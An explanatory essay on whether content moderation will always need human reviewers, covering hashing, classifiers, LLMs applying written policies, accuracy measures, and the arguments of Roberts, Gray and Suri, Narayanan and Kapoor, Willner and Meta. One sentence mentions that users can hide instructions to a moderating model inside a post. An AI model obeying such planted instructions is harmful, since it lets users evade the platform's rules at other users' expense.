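# Will content moderation always need human reviewers?

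## How moderation works and what people do in it

Content moderation means deciding whether users' posts, advertisements or accounts break a platform's rules or the law, and acting on those decisions. A platform can remove content, put it behind a warning screen, restrict it by age, show it to fewer people or ban the account. Large platforms use both software and human reviewers, many of whom work for outside contractors.

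Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), while Meta (2022) reported over 15,000 reviewers at its partner companies. At one billion posts a day, each reviewer would have to check about 67,000 daily, but a reviewer typically gets through hundreds. Software therefore screens everything first, and people see only a small remainder. People have long disagreed about whether human reviewers will always have to see some of it, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the work is being discussed.

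### The path of a post

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, describes the checks that a new video goes through. Other large platforms work in broadly the same way.

In one check, TikTok compares uploads against lists of "hashes", which are digital fingerprints of images that someone has already identified as child sexual abuse. Child-protection organisations keep these lists. TikTok also uses PhotoDNA, a tool that Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) explains that hashing finds copies and near-copies of known files. Because it relies on a person's earlier judgement of the original, hashing needs no new judgement for copies, but it cannot identify an image that nobody has seen before.

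New material needs a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to belong to a category such as hate speech. TikTok runs models over the images, audio, title, description and keywords before the video goes live. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta's AI division, write the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a policy. The system then flags the post if

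$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{content}, \text{policy}) \ge \tau$$

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Engineers choose τ by trying the model on posts whose correct labels they already have, until it meets a target for how many of its flags are right or how many violations it catches.

A platform usually wants more than one threshold. With invented numbers: above 0.98 the software removes the video, between 0.60 and 0.98 a person looks at it, and below 0.60 it goes up. TikTok reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. How much falls into the middle band varies enormously. YouTube tells its users that in most cases its systems only flag content for a trained reviewer. In the EU, by contrast, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them with no human review, as Social Media Today reported from the company's August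 disclosure. (TikTok's percentage covers removals only, so it leaves out every video that a reviewer watched and cleared.)

Videos in the middle band join a queue. Meta (2024) orders its queue by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Software also routes each case to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge. The reviewer applies a detailed version of the public rules, sometimes with added background, because a racial slur may be abuse from one user and self-description from another. If the case is too hard, the reviewer can escalate it to subject experts or the policy team, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024). A video that passes may be reviewed again if users report it, and TikTok sends some widely viewed videos to moderators for a second check.

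Lastly, the user can appeal. TikTok sends appeals to its moderators, and in the EU a user who loses can take the case to a certified dispute body outside the company. Platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million decisions EU users had appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), and the outside bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. First decisions are therefore often reversed on appeal, whether a machine or a person made them. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong.

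### Classifiers and large language models

Until recently, getting software to apply a moderation rule required people to label examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Policy staff write guidelines, human annotators use them to label a large batch of posts, and engineers train a classifier to reproduce those labels. The classifier learns from the labels and never receives the guidelines, so it also learns the annotators' misunderstandings. When the policy changes, the old labels are out of date, and relabelling all the posts is often impractical.

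A large language model (LLM) is a general model trained on vast amounts of text, and its input can include the written policy. The prompt that Liu and colleagues use contains an instruction, the policy broken into steps, the post, and account details such as the biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The model works through the steps and gives a verdict. Changing a rule can then be as simple as editing a sentence in the policy.

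With this method, a platform needs far fewer labels because it uses them to test the system rather than train it, but the method has weaknesses. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or altering capital letters and spacing, changed a model's answers. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), small changes in policy wording can reverse the decision on the same post. Users can also hide instructions to the model inside a post, and partly for this reason *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) rates the method as too unstable to use without separate evaluation. To check whether a prompt conveys the policy team's intent, someone has to compare the model's decisions with labels from people who know that intent.

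Running a large language model (LLM) on every post is often too slow and expensive, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). Platforms therefore commonly have smaller classifiers handle most posts and pass sarcasm, coded language and other ambiguous cases, which human reviewers used to handle, to an LLM.

### Five jobs

People do at least five separate jobs in content moderation, and a platform could automate some of them completely without changing others.

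*Deciding cases* is the job of contractors who work through a queue. It employs the most people, and Meta and TikTok have been cutting it. Whether the job survives depends largely on whether software decides cases as well as contractors do, at an acceptable cost.

Reviewers have mostly produced labels as a by-product of deciding cases. Reviewers at Meta mark which policy a post violates, and the company uses those records to train its models, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). YouTube says most of its systems rely on a continuous supply of "millions of data points from human reviews". A platform that stops deciding cases by hand also loses this supply of labels, so it matters how many labels the newer methods need. Liu and colleagues found that a few hundred examples, used in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers), often worked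 as well as tens of thousands used with the older method.

*Handling appeals and hard cases* takes more skill and far fewer people. Accuracy matters here too, but users also want somebody to listen to them, and better software may not satisfy that wish.

*Checking accuracy* means having someone more expert rejudge a sample of decisions. By 2018, Facebook was auditing a sample of its reviewers' decisions every week, and auditing the auditors, according to its *Hard Questions* (2018). A sample can be small compared with the traffic it represents, but the work is still slow. In the workflow that Liu and colleagues describe, policy makers label the first few hundred examples, spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, and then get a few hundred labels a week from them.

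*Writing the rules* is a different kind of task because the rules determine which moderation decisions are correct. An LLM could draft a platform's rule on graphic war footage, for example, and perhaps draft it well, but until someone adopts the rule, there are no correct answers to score a machine against.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says that as AI takes over more enforcement, it intends to keep people writing policy, training and evaluating the models, measuring performance, and making the riskiest decisions, including the final ruling when someone appeals a disabled account. Meta accurately describes this as people staying "at the center", but most cases would never reach a person under this plan.

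### Measuring accuracy

One invented example can illustrate the few measures used in arguments about whether machines are good enough. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 posts and finds that 100 break the rules. Everyone agrees to treat these labels as correct, which makes them the reference standard. A classifier then checks the same posts and flags 80.

| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
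|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules: 60/80, or 75%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier caught: 60/100, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

and it falls sharply if either one is poor. Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 verdicts that were right, is 94%. That sounds excellent until one notices that a program which flagged nothing would score 90%.

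Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.94. The chance agreement $p_e$ is what two judges would reach if one flagged 8% of posts at random and the other 10%: 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.836. Kappa is then 0.104/0.164, about 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong, if they have all misread a policy in the same way. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, use kappa to check whether labellers are consistent with one another, and treat correctness separately.

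Raising a classifier's precision usually lowers its recall. Suppose 100 posts break the rules, and engineers raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 40 posts, 38 of them correctly. Precision rises to 95%, but recall falls to 38%. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. That figure measures precision, so TikTok's systems could still have missed many posts that broke the rules.

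A classifier's precision also depends on how rare violations are. Suppose the first classifier, with the same hit rate and rate of false alarms, is used on a platform where one post in 1,000 breaks the rules. Out of 100,000 posts, it will catch 60 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 2,220 good ones, so its precision falls from 75% to under 3%.

### What "human-level" and "necessary" can mean

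A claim that a system moderates at human level needs a human attached to it. Often this is the typical contractor, working quickly through a queue. It can also be an expert, someone who helped to write the policy or trained for months with those who did. Or it can be the majority vote of a panel, which tends to beat its own members: if three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. (Real reviewers share guidelines and blind spots, so the actual gain is smaller.)

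The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues scored LLMs on sexual content against specialists' labels. The models did about as well as a single non-expert reviewer and worse than the specialists. Liu and colleagues also say their classifiers can surpass the average human but only approach expert accuracy. In its 2026 account, Meta says it compares a new system with its most experienced reviewers but deploys it once it consistently beats "our current methods", which is presumably a lower bar.

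"Necessary" is also ambiguous. People may be necessary for accuracy, meaning that decisions get worse without them. *Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (2019), a study commissioned by the British communications regulator Ofcom, took the view that "highly contextual, nuanced content" would need people for this reason for the foreseeable future. That claim depends on the technology available at the time, so better technology can make it false.

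People may still be needed to label training data, even on a platform where the software already outperforms the reviewers whose labels trained it. Whether they are depends on how quickly rules and language change and how many new examples the software needs to keep up.

People may also be necessary because the law or fairness requires them, whatever the error rates. Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms other than small ones to decide users' complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone. The duty applies to complaints but not to the original removal, so a platform may let software take down a video by itself if qualified staff supervise the handling of any objection from the uploader. Only a change in the law could lift that requirement, however accurate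 classifiers become.

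## The view that machines will always need human judgement

Sarah T. Roberts, a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent most of the 2010s researching the people who moderate social media. In July 2019 Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, asked her whether AI could do their work. Her answer, in The Verge's *Why AI can’t fix content moderation*, is probably the plainest statement of this view. She said that candid industry insiders could not foresee ever "taking humans entirely out of this loop". Roberts believed them, if only because "we need human intelligence to train the machines right".

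She did not think the work was too subtle for a computer. Since 2010 she had watched moderators follow what amounted to decision trees: if a post contains this, do that, otherwise go to line 20. Engineers could easily build a tool that worked the same way. By 2019 companies were also paying people full time to judge prepared sets of images, so that software could learn to copy their decisions and "ultimately, replace the humans".

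Roberts expected that plan to fall short for reasons beyond training. She agreed with Patel that people would always try to defeat the algorithm, and added that nobody can imagine every scenario in advance. She also said that somebody has to vet the decisions at various points. The best outcome she foresaw was a hybrid of people and software. In Fortune that month, Vanian (2019) described a hybrid in which software finds the offending part of a video so that the moderator doesn't have to watch the whole clip.

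Some of this is testimony that is now dated. Roberts did not name the insiders, and what they could envision in 2019, before models could read and apply a written policy, is weak evidence about what will always be true. She also said she had seen only increases in hiring, but Meta and TikTok have since reversed that trend.

According to Gerrard's book review (2020), the last chapter of Roberts's *Behind the Screen* (2019) explains why social media companies will "likely always" need human moderators. Powell and Van Buren's *Invisible Workers on the Global Assembly Line* describes a discussion where Roberts made a weaker claim. She said human oversight was unlikely to disappear completely "any time soon", and thought there might well be less of it. That forecast could be right about the near future and later stop being true, so the claim that companies will always need human moderators requires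 a reason that better technology cannot remove.

### The last mile of automation

The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri looked for such a reason in the history of automation. For *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), they spent five years studying people in the United States and India who do small online tasks that software cannot finish. One of them, Joan, worked from home in Houston, judging pictures that Twitter and Match.com users had flagged as offensive. She made about $40 in a ten-hour day. In Bangalore, Kala checked words and phrases for an internal Microsoft platform. She asked her teenage sons about slang she did not know because, she said, they were "more qualified to recognize these words than me."

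Gray and Suri found that software needed such workers for two reasons. Some questions were too unfamiliar for software to answer. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, a hashtag made from Mitt Romney's phrase "binders full of women" rose quickly on Twitter's list of trending topics, and Twitter needed people to work out immediately whether this was a hack, a glitch or real users. Software also could not learn without people. Before a search engine could find a "camelback couch", workers had to label at least a few hundred pictures of couches with curved backs.

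Gray and Suri call the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do the "last mile". Engineers who close one gap go on to attempt something harder, which opens another. Gray and Suri call this the "paradox of automation's last mile", in which "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans". In their account, moderation began this way. When the web became mainstream, platforms had far more content to police than their automated tools could handle, so they brought in people like Joan and Kala, whose judgements then improved the tools.

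The paradox is plausible as a claim about work in general, but it doesn't mean that any particular job will always need people. Gray and Suri write that workers who have trained a system "move on to the next tasks". Camelback couches keep their shape, so people can stop labelling them once a system has learned to recognise them. If Joan stopped judging flagged pictures and started checking Uber drivers' selfies, another task in the book, her work would still be consistent with the paradox, but moderation would have one fewer reviewer.

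The paradox will keep people in moderation only if moderation continues to produce questions that software cannot answer. Gray and Suri give some reasons to expect this. They contrast moderation with the board game Go, which computers mastered because its rules never change and everyone agrees on what winning means. In moderation, slang changes constantly, and unforeseen events can alter what a post means. Gray later repeated the point about moderation in particular in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Robots are Coming, but We’ll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass*, arguing that AI falls short on interpretive or irregular tasks unless people are involved.

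But each of these needs may be brief. Another example in *Ghost Work* is a sudden natural disaster, when people search online for terms the software hasn't processed before. The software needs human help immediately, but only until it has learned the new terms. Gray and Suri say only that "we can't be sure" whether full automation will ever arrive, which is a weaker claim than saying it never will.

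### Who draws the line

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, devoted a chapter of their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) to why AI can't fix social media. In an early preview, AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, they set out the case for automation. Facebook has a record of its moderators' judgements on millions of posts, so the argument is that it could train a model to find the patterns in those judgements and let the model take over.

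Narayanan and Kapoor name context as one obstacle, though they allow that engineers may someday solve this problem. A man photographed his toddler's infected genitals to send to a doctor, and Google's software mistook the picture for child sexual abuse, reported him to the police and closed his account. The difficulty of judging context is the usual reason for keeping human reviewers. Sarah Myers West of New York University's AI Now Institute likewise said that AI was decent at catching the most obviously harmful material, but that nuanced cases needed human moderation.

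They consider the other obstacle much deeper: "AI can't make policy, only implement it." Once people have labelled thousands of images as acceptable or unacceptable nudity, software can learn where the line is. But new cases keep making people ask where the line should be, and the answer depends on what they value.

When Hendrix (2024) asked Narayanan the chapter's question in *AI Snake Oil*, an interview named after the book, Narayanan gave the example of "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Facebook took it down around 2016, and many people, including Narayanan, assumed that a poor classifier had detected nudity without accounting for the photograph's history. He later learned from a book by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie that Facebook's policy staff had already discussed the photograph, decided it could not stay up despite its historical importance,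 and put it in the moderators' training materials. A flawless classifier would therefore have removed it too, because the rule that people were angry about required it.

The example makes a good case for having people write the rules, but a much weaker one for having people review posts. Policy staff made the decision about "Napalm Girl", and a trained reviewer would have applied it just as software would. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less accept this. They told Hendrix that software could take over a lot of the "gnarly labor" of tens of thousands of moderators, many in poor countries, though they do not expect all of it to be automated.

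The claim that "AI can't make policy" holds up better as a claim about authority than as one about skill. Language models can already draft rules, so it is doubtful that they lack the skill. But a platform's rules express what the company is willing to stand behind, and somebody at the company has to make that choice, even if the models improve.

The book came out just as the technology was changing. In teaching notes from 2024, AI as Normal Technology's *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the use of general-purpose models in moderation "relatively niche". They asked students which of the chapter's limitations such models might remove, but didn't answer the question themselves. AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* says a second edition came out in September 2025 with a new preface and epilogue. The chapter on social media was probably not rewritten,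 since the next chapter, Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why Do Myths About AI Persist?* (2025), still starts on page 227. Newer models are more likely to reduce the problem of context than the other obstacle Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### The training argument in four steps

None of these writers sets the training argument out formally. Put together from what they say, it runs:

1. Moderation software learns what is acceptable from human decisions.
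2. Software cannot judge better than the decisions it learned from.
3. Rules, language and users' tactics keep changing.
4. Therefore platforms will always need people to moderate content.

An article in Quartz illustrates the first premise with Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that spots harmful comments. Jigsaw blamed the tool's early mistakes on a shortage of labelled data. Perspective's training data had too few examples for it to learn that "race war" is harmful in some places and harmless in a scholarly article. The premise applies less strictly to large language models, which can follow a written policy with few or no labelled examples. These models still depend on human judgement because people write the policy, but writing a policy once is very different from continually judging individual posts.

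The remaining steps contain two separate claims. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the software can be at most as good as the reviewers it learns from. Premises 1 and 3 together imply that it will keep needing new labels, because past decisions do not cover new slang.

Oddly, the ceiling does little to support the conclusion. Suppose reviewers get 90% of cases right, and software trained on their decisions also reaches 90% and can go no higher. A platform that replaced the reviewers would make the same 100 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, and would save their wages. A ceiling at human level is a reason to keep people only while the software remains below it. If the software manages 85%, replacing the reviewers costs another 50 mistakes per 1,000. That is a real cost, but it shrinks with each better model, so it cannot justify the word "always". (Whether there is a ceiling at all is a matter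 for experiment.)

The need for fresh labels is the better argument that machines will always need human judgement. Kapoor told Hendrix that when platforms clamped down on communities that discuss eating disorders, the communities switched to slang that the platforms were not looking for. Software that gets 97% of last year's posts right may fail to recognise a word those users adopted last week. If the platform trains the software on that word, they can pick another. Language will keep changing however good the models become, and some users will change theirs on purpose. It remains uncertain how many labels each change requires and whether people have to provide them.

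Either claim could also be false while the other is true. An experiment in which software outperforms the people who trained it would refute the claim of a ceiling, but that software might still be unable to handle new slang. A model that needed only a handful of new labels a month could still make worse decisions than a person.

### From training to reviewing

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because training a system is different from reviewing posts. People who train a system judge examples that engineers have picked out, so that the software treats future posts differently. Reviewers look at live posts and have the power to change what happens to them. A system could therefore need people to train it without needing them to review posts afterwards.

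Roberts's own evidence shows that labelling data for moderation software and reviewing live content can be separate jobs. The full-time labellers she described in 2019 worked on prepared data rather than "live content". A platform could let software decide every case and employ a similar team to keep the software up to date. It would then have no human reviewers, but the insiders' prediction would still be correct, because humans would not have been taken "entirely out of this loop".

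The two jobs also need very different numbers of people, as some invented figures show. Suppose software passes 100,000 cases a day to reviewers, who each decide 500. The platform needs 200 of them. Now suppose that the software decides everything itself, but has to learn 50 new terms, tactics or rule changes a week, each from 400 examples that three people label independently. That makes 60,000 judgements a week. At 500 a day, five days a week, 24 people can do it. If the number of posts doubles, the first platform needs 400 reviewers while the second may still need about 24 labellers. (Perhaps somewhat more, since new users bring new languages and new tricks.)

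The need for people to train the software supports a need for human reviewers only if someone must also check the software's decisions after it makes them. Roberts said that someone must, but with an "of course" and no further argument.

In the interview with Hendrix, Narayanan replied that new kinds of speech constantly test a company's policy, and that to make new policy the company needs "frontline workers" who see every day which grey areas have just appeared. This is the defenders' best reply because, if he is right, training and reviewing can't be kept apart for long, since someone has to notice a new slang term before anyone can label examples of it.

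The software may not help reviewers notice unfamiliar code words. If a platform sends reviewers only posts with middling scores, a post that uses a new code word for starving oneself may score 0.05, as an innocent remark would, and be published without review. The classifier is confident but wrong, so the post isn't escalated. Users may not report it either, if the only people who understand it welcome it. Someone who reads live posts, including those the software has passed, has a chance of catching it.

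The posts that the software classifies with low confidence fill the review queue, and they are often the most useful examples for training it. A reviewer's decision also serves as a training label, so a company that has to pay for the label anyway gets the review at almost no extra cost.

How many people would this reply keep in work? If a new code word appears in one post in 10,000, the chance of meeting it at least once in a random sample of *n* posts is

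$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which reaches 95% when *n* is about 30,000. At 500 posts a day each, 60 people could read such a sample every day. For a word that appears in one post in 100,000, it would take about 600 people. That is a substantial workforce, though a small one beside the 15,000 reviewers that Meta reported at its partner companies in 2022.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Readers may see a code word without recognising it, in which case the platform would need more readers or better ones. Software that detects sudden changes in vocabulary could direct readers to the right posts, so the platform would need far fewer of them. Either way, readers would be sampling posts to find out what is new, and nobody would check most of the software's decisions. The sample needed to catch a word that appears in a given share of posts is also practically the same size on a platform with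 ten million posts a day as on one with a billion.

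## The view that automation will replace human reviewers

The claim that automation will replace human reviewers has a strong version and a more common one. In the strong version, software would do all moderation work, including deciding cases and appeals, checking its own accuracy and rewriting the rules. In the more common version, software would decide nearly all cases, while a much smaller staff would write the rules, audit the results and hear the most serious appeals.

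Hardly anyone argues that automation will replace human reviewers entirely, although commentators sometimes attribute something like this view to the industry. Feerst (2022), in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, called highly accurate AI "the assumed inevitable end point" of moderation, but he claimed only that such software would greatly reduce the need for moderators. Lev-Ram (2018), in *Why Thousands of Human Moderators Won't Fix Toxic Content on Social Media*, guessed that technology companies saw their new moderators as "a temporary patch", though she expected a few people to keep working alongside the software.

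Dave Willner comes closest to the strong version of this view. He was one of Facebook's original moderators, wrote some of its first content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. After a talk at Harvard in March 2024, someone asked him when a company could moderate entirely with AI. Willner (2024), in *moderating AI and moderating with AI*, answered that a company could already do so for text if it was relaxed about the cost. His pessimistic estimate was about five years, mainly because bureaucracies are slow to adopt new things. He also thought European rules requiring a human answer were mistaken, because models would soon give more accurate and more satisfying answers than people do.

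But in the same session Willner said that people would still have to oversee the software and work on policy, so he holds the common version of this view, as does Meta. Roberts also expected a hybrid of people and software, so she differs from them mostly over the contractors who work through the queue.

### The forecasts and how they fared

At a US Senate hearing on 10 April 2018, Senator John Thune asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, how the company told hate speech from legitimate political argument. According to the hearing record published by the U.S. Congress, Zuckerberg called hate speech one of the hardest problems for AI, because it depends on nuances of language and most users did not write in English. In contrast, he said, 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaida material that Facebook removed was already being flagged by software before any person saw it. He was optimistic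 that "over a 5- to 10-year period" AI tools would grasp some of the nuances of hate speech and flag posts more accurately.

Zuckerberg predicted that flagging would improve, but he did not predict fewer reviewers. In the same answer, he said Facebook would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year.

Three years later he told another congressional hearing that AI carried out more than 95% of Facebook's hate speech removals. Feerst quotes the figure and asks, sarcastically, whether the problem is now solved. The figure is a share of removals, so it doesn't show how much hate speech stays up. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 100 of them, 95 by software, then the software's share is 95% and 900 messages are still up. The figure also doesn't count the harmless posts that the software took down.

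The period Zuckerberg named runs from April 2023 to April 2028, and large language models came into use for moderation just as it began. His forecast has largely come true for written English. By late 2025, a fairly small model could apply detailed hate speech policies with an F1 score of about 0.9. The forecast is more doubtful for other languages. In November 2026, Meta employees complained that the company's systems still struggled with nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*), though Meta rejects their account.

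The "temporary patch" of human review lasted longer than the phrase suggests. Facebook had 7,500 moderators when Lev-Ram was writing. Four years later, Meta reported more than 15,000 at its partner companies, though the two counts may not cover the same staff. The companies kept hiring moderators even though they had better classifiers throughout those years.

### Willner's case for applying policy directly

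Willner starts by dividing moderation into values, which determine what the rules should be, and classification, which sorts posts according to those rules. He thinks the public argues too much about values. Around 2009, Facebook faced protests for removing breastfeeding photographs. Willner did not find the question of whether mothers should be able to post them very interesting. To him, the difficulty was getting a large group of reviewers to consistently distinguish those photographs from other nudity.

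He says in Iyer's *Transcript* (2024) of the talk that people are poor at this kind of sorting. Few can use a hundred-page rulebook to make a thousand decisions a day, so policy writers keep the rules to five or six pages. Even then, reviewers read the rules a few times, form a rough idea of them, and work from that idea until a manager corrects them. Older classifiers learn the same faults from reviewers' labels.

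A large language model can work from the policy itself. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 months before its release, and Willner says that within a week or two he and a few engineers got it to agree with his decisions more than 90% of the time. That is impressive for two weeks' work, but it measures agreement with one expert, who could keep rewriting the instructions until the model agreed with him. OpenAI published an account of this kind of test in 2023.

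In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (January 2024), Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, the former head of Facebook's civic integrity team, found that models lost track of long instructions, cost too much and were too slow to check posts as users submitted them. They predicted that smaller, specialised models would solve these problems, and then founded a company, Zentropi, to build one. They therefore have a commercial interest in being right. Palla and colleagues, who have no stake in Zentropi, also call the use of written policies as prompts a "transformative development".

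Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting model in *CoPE*. CoPE has 9 billion parameters, about 1% of their estimate for the largest models, and runs on a single consumer graphics card. They trained it on contradictory examples so that it would follow the policy it is given. For example, one hate speech policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few, so the same insulting post would violate the first policy but not the second. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get one of the two wrong, so it must use the text of the policy to get both right.

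They also needed far less human labelling than usual. They wrote a policy, had a language model reword it, and used a labelling tool built on GPT-4 to classify the same posts under both wordings. People then looked mainly at the posts where the two sets of labels differed, and rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the two sets agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

CoPE scored 0.91 for hate speech on posts and policies held back from its training, against 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. On a public hate speech dataset, both scored 0.84. CoPE's weakest category was harassment, at 0.73, perhaps because harassment often depends on who is speaking to whom. The tests covered only English text, and the policies left out anything that required judging whether a statement was true or what its author intended. Chakrabarti and colleagues also used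 only policies clear enough for people to agree on. The scores are therefore evidence of how well the models apply clear rules, but they are little evidence of how well the models would handle the posts that reviewers find hardest.

A law professor in the Harvard audience thought that Willner had separated values from classification too neatly. The professor said that applying a broad rule to a particular case involves values at every step, and that often there is no correct answer. A court settles the matter for a time, and people accept the ruling if they trust the process. Willner agreed that values and classification can't be fully separated. But he pointed out that the rules a company publishes are vague summaries, while its reviewers follow extremely detailed internal rules, written so that thousands of people will reach the same answer.

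This reply is strong for frontline reviewers. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that companies largely forbid them to use discretion, and Roberts had also watched them work through decision trees. A platform that replaces them with software loses less human judgement than it might seem to, because it already allowed them little discretion. The reply doesn't cover the specialists who take escalated cases, since a case usually reaches them when the detailed rules don't settle it.

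### Six arguments for letting software decide

The oldest argument for replacing human reviewers is the volume of content. By Feerst's count, users were uploading more than 700,000 hours of video to YouTube every day in 2022. YouTube had limited its moderators to four hours of viewing a day, so watching everything once would have taken at least 175,000 people, with no days off. Nobody disputes that software has to screen the uploads, but people could still review the small share that it flags as doubtful. As generated content multiplies, that share will produce a longer queue unless the software gets better at deciding the cases itself.

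Willner offers evidence that human reviewers are inconsistent. At Facebook, twelve full-time employees with a year's experience separately sorted images of suspected child sexual abuse by whether to report them to the US clearing house for such material. They agreed only about 40% of the time.

The figure sounds worse than it is. If twelve people choose between two options, the average pair must agree at least 45% of the time, even when the group splits six against six. Willner's 40% must therefore mean something stricter, presumably that all twelve gave the same answer. If each person is right with probability *p*, and they make their mistakes independently, then

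$$p^{12} + (1-p)^{12} = 0.4$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.93. Reviewers who were each right 93% of the time would produce Willner's result, and any two of them would agree on about 86% of images. An error rate of 7% is still alarming for material this serious, but it is a long way from having no common standard.

Software also makes mistakes, and a single model tends to repeat the same one across millions of posts. Willner prefers this because engineers can study a fixed set of biases and correct for them. Human reviewers' biases change as staff come and go, and at Airbnb, where he also worked, outsourced safety staff stayed about nine months on average. Feerst replies that if fifty people can't agree whether a post breaks the rules, automation will only produce the same disputed outcomes faster. He is right that no model can make the public agree on what hate speech is. But a platform has to choose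 one definition, and users are then better off if it applies that definition consistently to everyone.

One argument for automation is that it is hard to staff human review in every language. Willner estimates that covering one language around the clock takes at least 21 people, which is hard to justify for a language with few posts. A single model can divide its capacity among many languages as needed. Meta (2026) says that its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. However, a system can cover a language without moderating it accurately. Willner warned at Harvard that models would become good at small languages only if developers deliberately trained them for it, and a company needs people who speak a language to check whether its model interprets it correctly.

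Software that works from a written policy can also adopt a new rule faster than human reviewers can. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, describes making a tool in about an hour to block requests for AI-generated nude images of real people. He spent half an hour on a first draft of the policy and another half-hour on difficult cases. If users find a way round it, he can edit the policy. He tested the tool only on examples he had collected from X, and expects it to do somewhat worse on others. Even so, policy writers could only guess how human reviewers would respond to a new wording, whereas with software they can try it on thousands of posts and see the results the same day.

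The argument from cost applies more to the review queue than to the first screening. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that a call to a large model often costs a cent or more. At one cent per call, checking a billion posts a day would cost about $3.7 billion a year. But if a contractor costs $50 a day in total and decides 500 cases, each decision costs ten cents, compared with one cent for the model. A platform could then save money by giving the contractor's queue to an expensive model, even if it can't afford to run that model on every post.

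Finally, reviewing harms some of the people who do it. In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor, sued Facebook in California, saying that the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. Other moderators joined the case, *Scola v. Facebook*, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle it. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators, an average of about $4,600 each before legal fees. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement did not establish how many moderators had become ill.

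Companies have tried to reduce the harm with counselling, breaks and limits such as YouTube's. Willner compares these measures to designing "a better radiation suit" when a robot could do the job. He accepts that contractors will lose work, but doubts that this is bad in itself if the work is dangerous.

Of the six arguments, this one depends least on machines being better than people. A platform could reasonably accept slightly less accurate software if it spared thousands of people from watching violence all day. But the argument applies only to disturbing material, and Willner himself says that much of the job is dull. Automation also would not end the exposure entirely, since someone would still have to look at disturbing posts to check the software's decisions.

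### Meta's division of work

Meta set out its version of this view in March 2026, saying AI would take over work "better-suited to technology". Its examples were repetitive review of graphic content, where the case for sparing people is strongest, and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change their tactics.

The second example is surprising because defenders of human review usually cite changing tactics as a reason to keep people. Meta says its newer systems adapt to new code words and slang faster than its old methods did. That may be true once somebody has noticed the new tactic. In its fuller description of the plan, Meta expects both staff and software to watch for trends, so it has not completely automated the work of spotting them.

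Meta reportedly aims to hand over to AI more than 90% of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Meta would keep some human reviewers but rely less on outside contractors. Experts would still make "the most complex, high‑impact decisions", such as those on reports to the police and appeals against losing an account.

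Meta also says that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" but helps the company apply it more consistently. This is fair if it refers to the judgement used to write a rule, which the software then applies to billions of posts. But it is misleading about the judgement of contractors who decide whether a rule covers a particular post, because Meta plans to replace that judgement.

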